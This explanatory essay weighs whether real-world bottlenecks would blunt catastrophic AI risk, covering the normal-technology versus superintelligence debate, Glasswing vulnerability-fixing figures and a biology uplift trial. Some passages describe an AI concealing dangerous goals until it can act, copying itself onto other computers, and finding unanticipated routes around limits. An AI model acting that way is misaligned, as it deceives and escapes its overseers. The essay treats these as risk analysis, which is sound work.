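In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger comes from power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than from intelligence. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but think people can stop it from turning that capability into dangerous amounts of power. For example, an AI that is brilliant at designing medicines can't give them to anyone unless a hospital lets it. The distinction is much less reassuring in software, where an AI that can break into a computer gains power over it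 without permission.

### Whether known limits would hold

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known book on the pessimistic side, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI. They don't expect the known limits to save us.

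*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the book's online material, accepts the reasoning behind Amdahl's law. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only 2.5 times as fast.

But they expect a fast thinker to work on whatever is slowing it down. It could find the answer in old data, invent a quicker test, or run many tests at once, each less reliable. It could also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They compare this to GPS satellites that carried two clocks, one adjusted for Einstein's theory of relativity and one not.

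Building for every possibility, like testing every combination of options at once, soon involves too many cases to manage. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, whose researchers used better methods to map most of the genome in the final two years. The example shows that people can greatly improve a slow step, but the project still took 13 of its planned 15 years.

They argue more broadly that a superintelligence would be very good at finding routes nobody else had considered, so a known limit may block only the routes we know. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about chess. A person playing a top chess program can be sure it will win without being able to predict its moves.

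Chess programs reliably beat people when both sides start with the same pieces, but a person with enough extra pieces can beat any program. People likewise start with nearly all of the world's factories, laboratories and weapons, and nobody knows how much intelligence an AI would need to overcome that advantage. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity as one of three questions the book leaves open.

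To work out how large a lead a catastrophe would need, someone would have to estimate how long an AI with specified abilities and resources would take to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that almost nobody makes such estimates. Without them, claims that an AI "would find a way" or "would hit a bottleneck" are mostly guesses.

### Whether slow adoption gives people time

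Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will be slow to trust AI with anything dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could safely expand each round of testing only a little. Similarly, an AI would have to do well in less important jobs before anyone let it make decisions that could cause a catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning we don't know whether the risk is above zero. They also leave out military AI, which is a large gap in an analysis of catastrophic risk.

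The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for detecting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and little prevents an AI company from using its newest model the day it is ready.

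In November 2025, members of both camps wrote in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI would be a normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best people can do. They also agreed that it wouldn't be normal if it reached that point within a decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need long experience of the real world to get there, while the *AI 2027* team expects automated AI research to be enough.

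Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts are arguably evidence that AI did so in mathematics more than two years earlier. This is a reason to be careful with any estimate of how much time people have, including those from the camp that expects fast progress.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson praised the "normal" view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* but asked what would happen if it was wrong. If AI can improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage.

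Kapoor and Narayanan corrected a common misreading of their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their response to Thompson's case for government restrictions. They use slow adoption to predict effects on jobs and the economy, but they don't rely on it to prevent misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a cautious organisation to change how it works.

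To counter misuse, they rely on AI helping defenders as well as attackers, and on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They estimate that restricting access to advanced models would delay misuse by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only that far behind the most advanced ones. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little to improve resilience.

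Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise warns that AI could create problems much faster than human institutions are designed to handle them. So the two sides largely agree that today's response is slow, but disagree about whether people can speed it up in time.

### Finding and fixing flaws in software

A software attack needs few physical steps because its targets are already running. Defence takes more steps, because someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, then write, test and release a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

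The attacker also needs only a few flaws, while defenders have to deal with nearly all of them. If defenders fix 99% of 500 serious flaws, five remain. An attacker with a 20% chance of finding each one has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Defenders can reduce the danger by using several barriers, so that one flaw isn't enough.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far fixing software flaws can fall behind finding them. Since April 2026, the company has let selected partners use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. It also reports flaws to open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) and keeps a public ledger. The security firm VulnCheck has followed the ledger. The table compares figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming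 Findings* (2026).

| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a review by VulnCheck, which counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

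*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000, and most had not reached a maintainer. At that rate, checking the other 23,000 would take almost two years. If freely available models are only a few months behind Anthropic's, attackers could find many of the same flaws long before then.

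The ledger probably makes defenders look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Some findings also don't need fixing. According to VulnCheck, cURL's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported at the end of November that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed fixes for 629, or 12%. The number of vulnerabilities was almost the same as in VulnCheck's count four weeks earlier, but the number of recorded fixes had nearly tripled. Some of that increase may be due to late record-keeping.

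AI can do more of this work itself. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted the fixes. According to the EconoTimes headline, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, where it didn't need to persuade outside volunteers. Those issues may have been easier, but the contrast suggests that much of the delay comes from having to involve so many people, a problem that a cleverer AI would only partly solve.

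So far, attackers seem to have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it credited to Anthropic. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

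This is evidence that attackers can benefit from AI without being more inventive than the defenders, though not that they could cause a catastrophe with software alone. People can often restore damaged systems from backups, but a long power failure could kill many people before engineers repaired the grid. Bengio and colleagues also worry that an AI could use hacking as a first step, to steal money or copy itself onto other computers.

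### Physical steps in biology

An attack with a biological weapon requires much more than information. Kapoor and Narayanan list materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge. These requirements slow attackers down and give other people chances to stop them, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The best public test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 novices to carry out biological tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models available in mid-2025 and others with only the internet. AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core set of tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without).

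That is reassuring about those models, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the completion rate to about 23%, by the sample-size formula used for drug trials. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Newer models may help more, because they are much more capable than those of mid-2025 and may be better at noticing a beginner's mistakes. Novices may also have failed to ask for the help they needed, which matters less with a model that offers guidance without being asked. The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI would help an experienced biologist, or about an AI that directed laboratory robots.

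But higher test scores wouldn't show that newer models make a difference. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. The gap was between knowing how to do the work and actually doing it, and only another laboratory trial can show whether that gap has closed.

If an attack did get through these steps, the defenders would then face slow steps of their own. Bengio and colleagues argue that even people with friendly superintelligent AI might need months or years to develop, test, make and distribute a vaccine. Covid supports their argument. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, so designing it instantly would have saved only those few days. Regulators in the US and Britain didn't authorise any covid vaccine until December.

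Such delays are especially harmful because infections can grow exponentially. If they double every week and nobody changes their behaviour, a ten-week delay multiplies them about a thousandfold. But people can respond before they have a vaccine. Masks, clean air and rapid tests slow a disease's spread, and governments can stockpile or install them before an attack.

### When delay helps defenders

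The same bottleneck can affect the two sides very differently, so it's worth asking whose work it slows down.

| Bottleneck | Effect on attackers | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| People checking AI findings | Small, since one good flaw may be enough | Large, since they have thousands to check |
| Installing software updates | None, and delays give them more time | Large for hospitals and other systems that can't easily stop |
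| Laboratory skill and equipment | Large | Small, since they already have both |
| Clinical trials | None | Months or years |
| Advanced chips | Large if the attack needs many copies of an AI | Smaller, since they own most of the chips |

Attackers don't need regulators' approval and may not care about side effects. Defenders usually have more people, money and computing power, can inspect their own systems and can prepare before they know who will attack. A shortage of chips or laboratory skill therefore tends to help defenders, while a shortage of reviewers or a slow approval process tends to help attackers.

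Even a delay that falls mainly on attackers helps only if defenders use it. The few months before others catch up with a leading model could be enough to fix the most dangerous flaws, if somebody has already checked them and the maintainers have time. Otherwise, attackers later get similar tools at lower cost and find the same flaws unfixed. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year, so a search for flaws that costs $1 million today would cost about $62,500 in two years.

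Slowing everyone down equally isn't always possible. *AI is not normal technology* warns against holding defenders back while their adversaries speed up. It also points out that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still not be normal.

A delay can also hide a growing lead. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI weaker than people would have good reason to conceal dangerous goals until it could achieve them. If it needed robots to replace human workers, slow robot production might delay it for years while nothing seemed wrong. Suppose the number of flaws it could find each month doubled every four months during this time, while the number defenders could fix each month grew by half each year. If the two numbers started equal, after two years the AI could find about 28 times as many flaws as defenders could fix.

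People can benefit from such a delay only if they know what is happening inside AI companies. Both camps in the Asterisk essay therefore want companies to publish safety incidents and trends in what their AI can do, and want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also think using AI widely can help, because defenders learn to use it before they face a serious attack.
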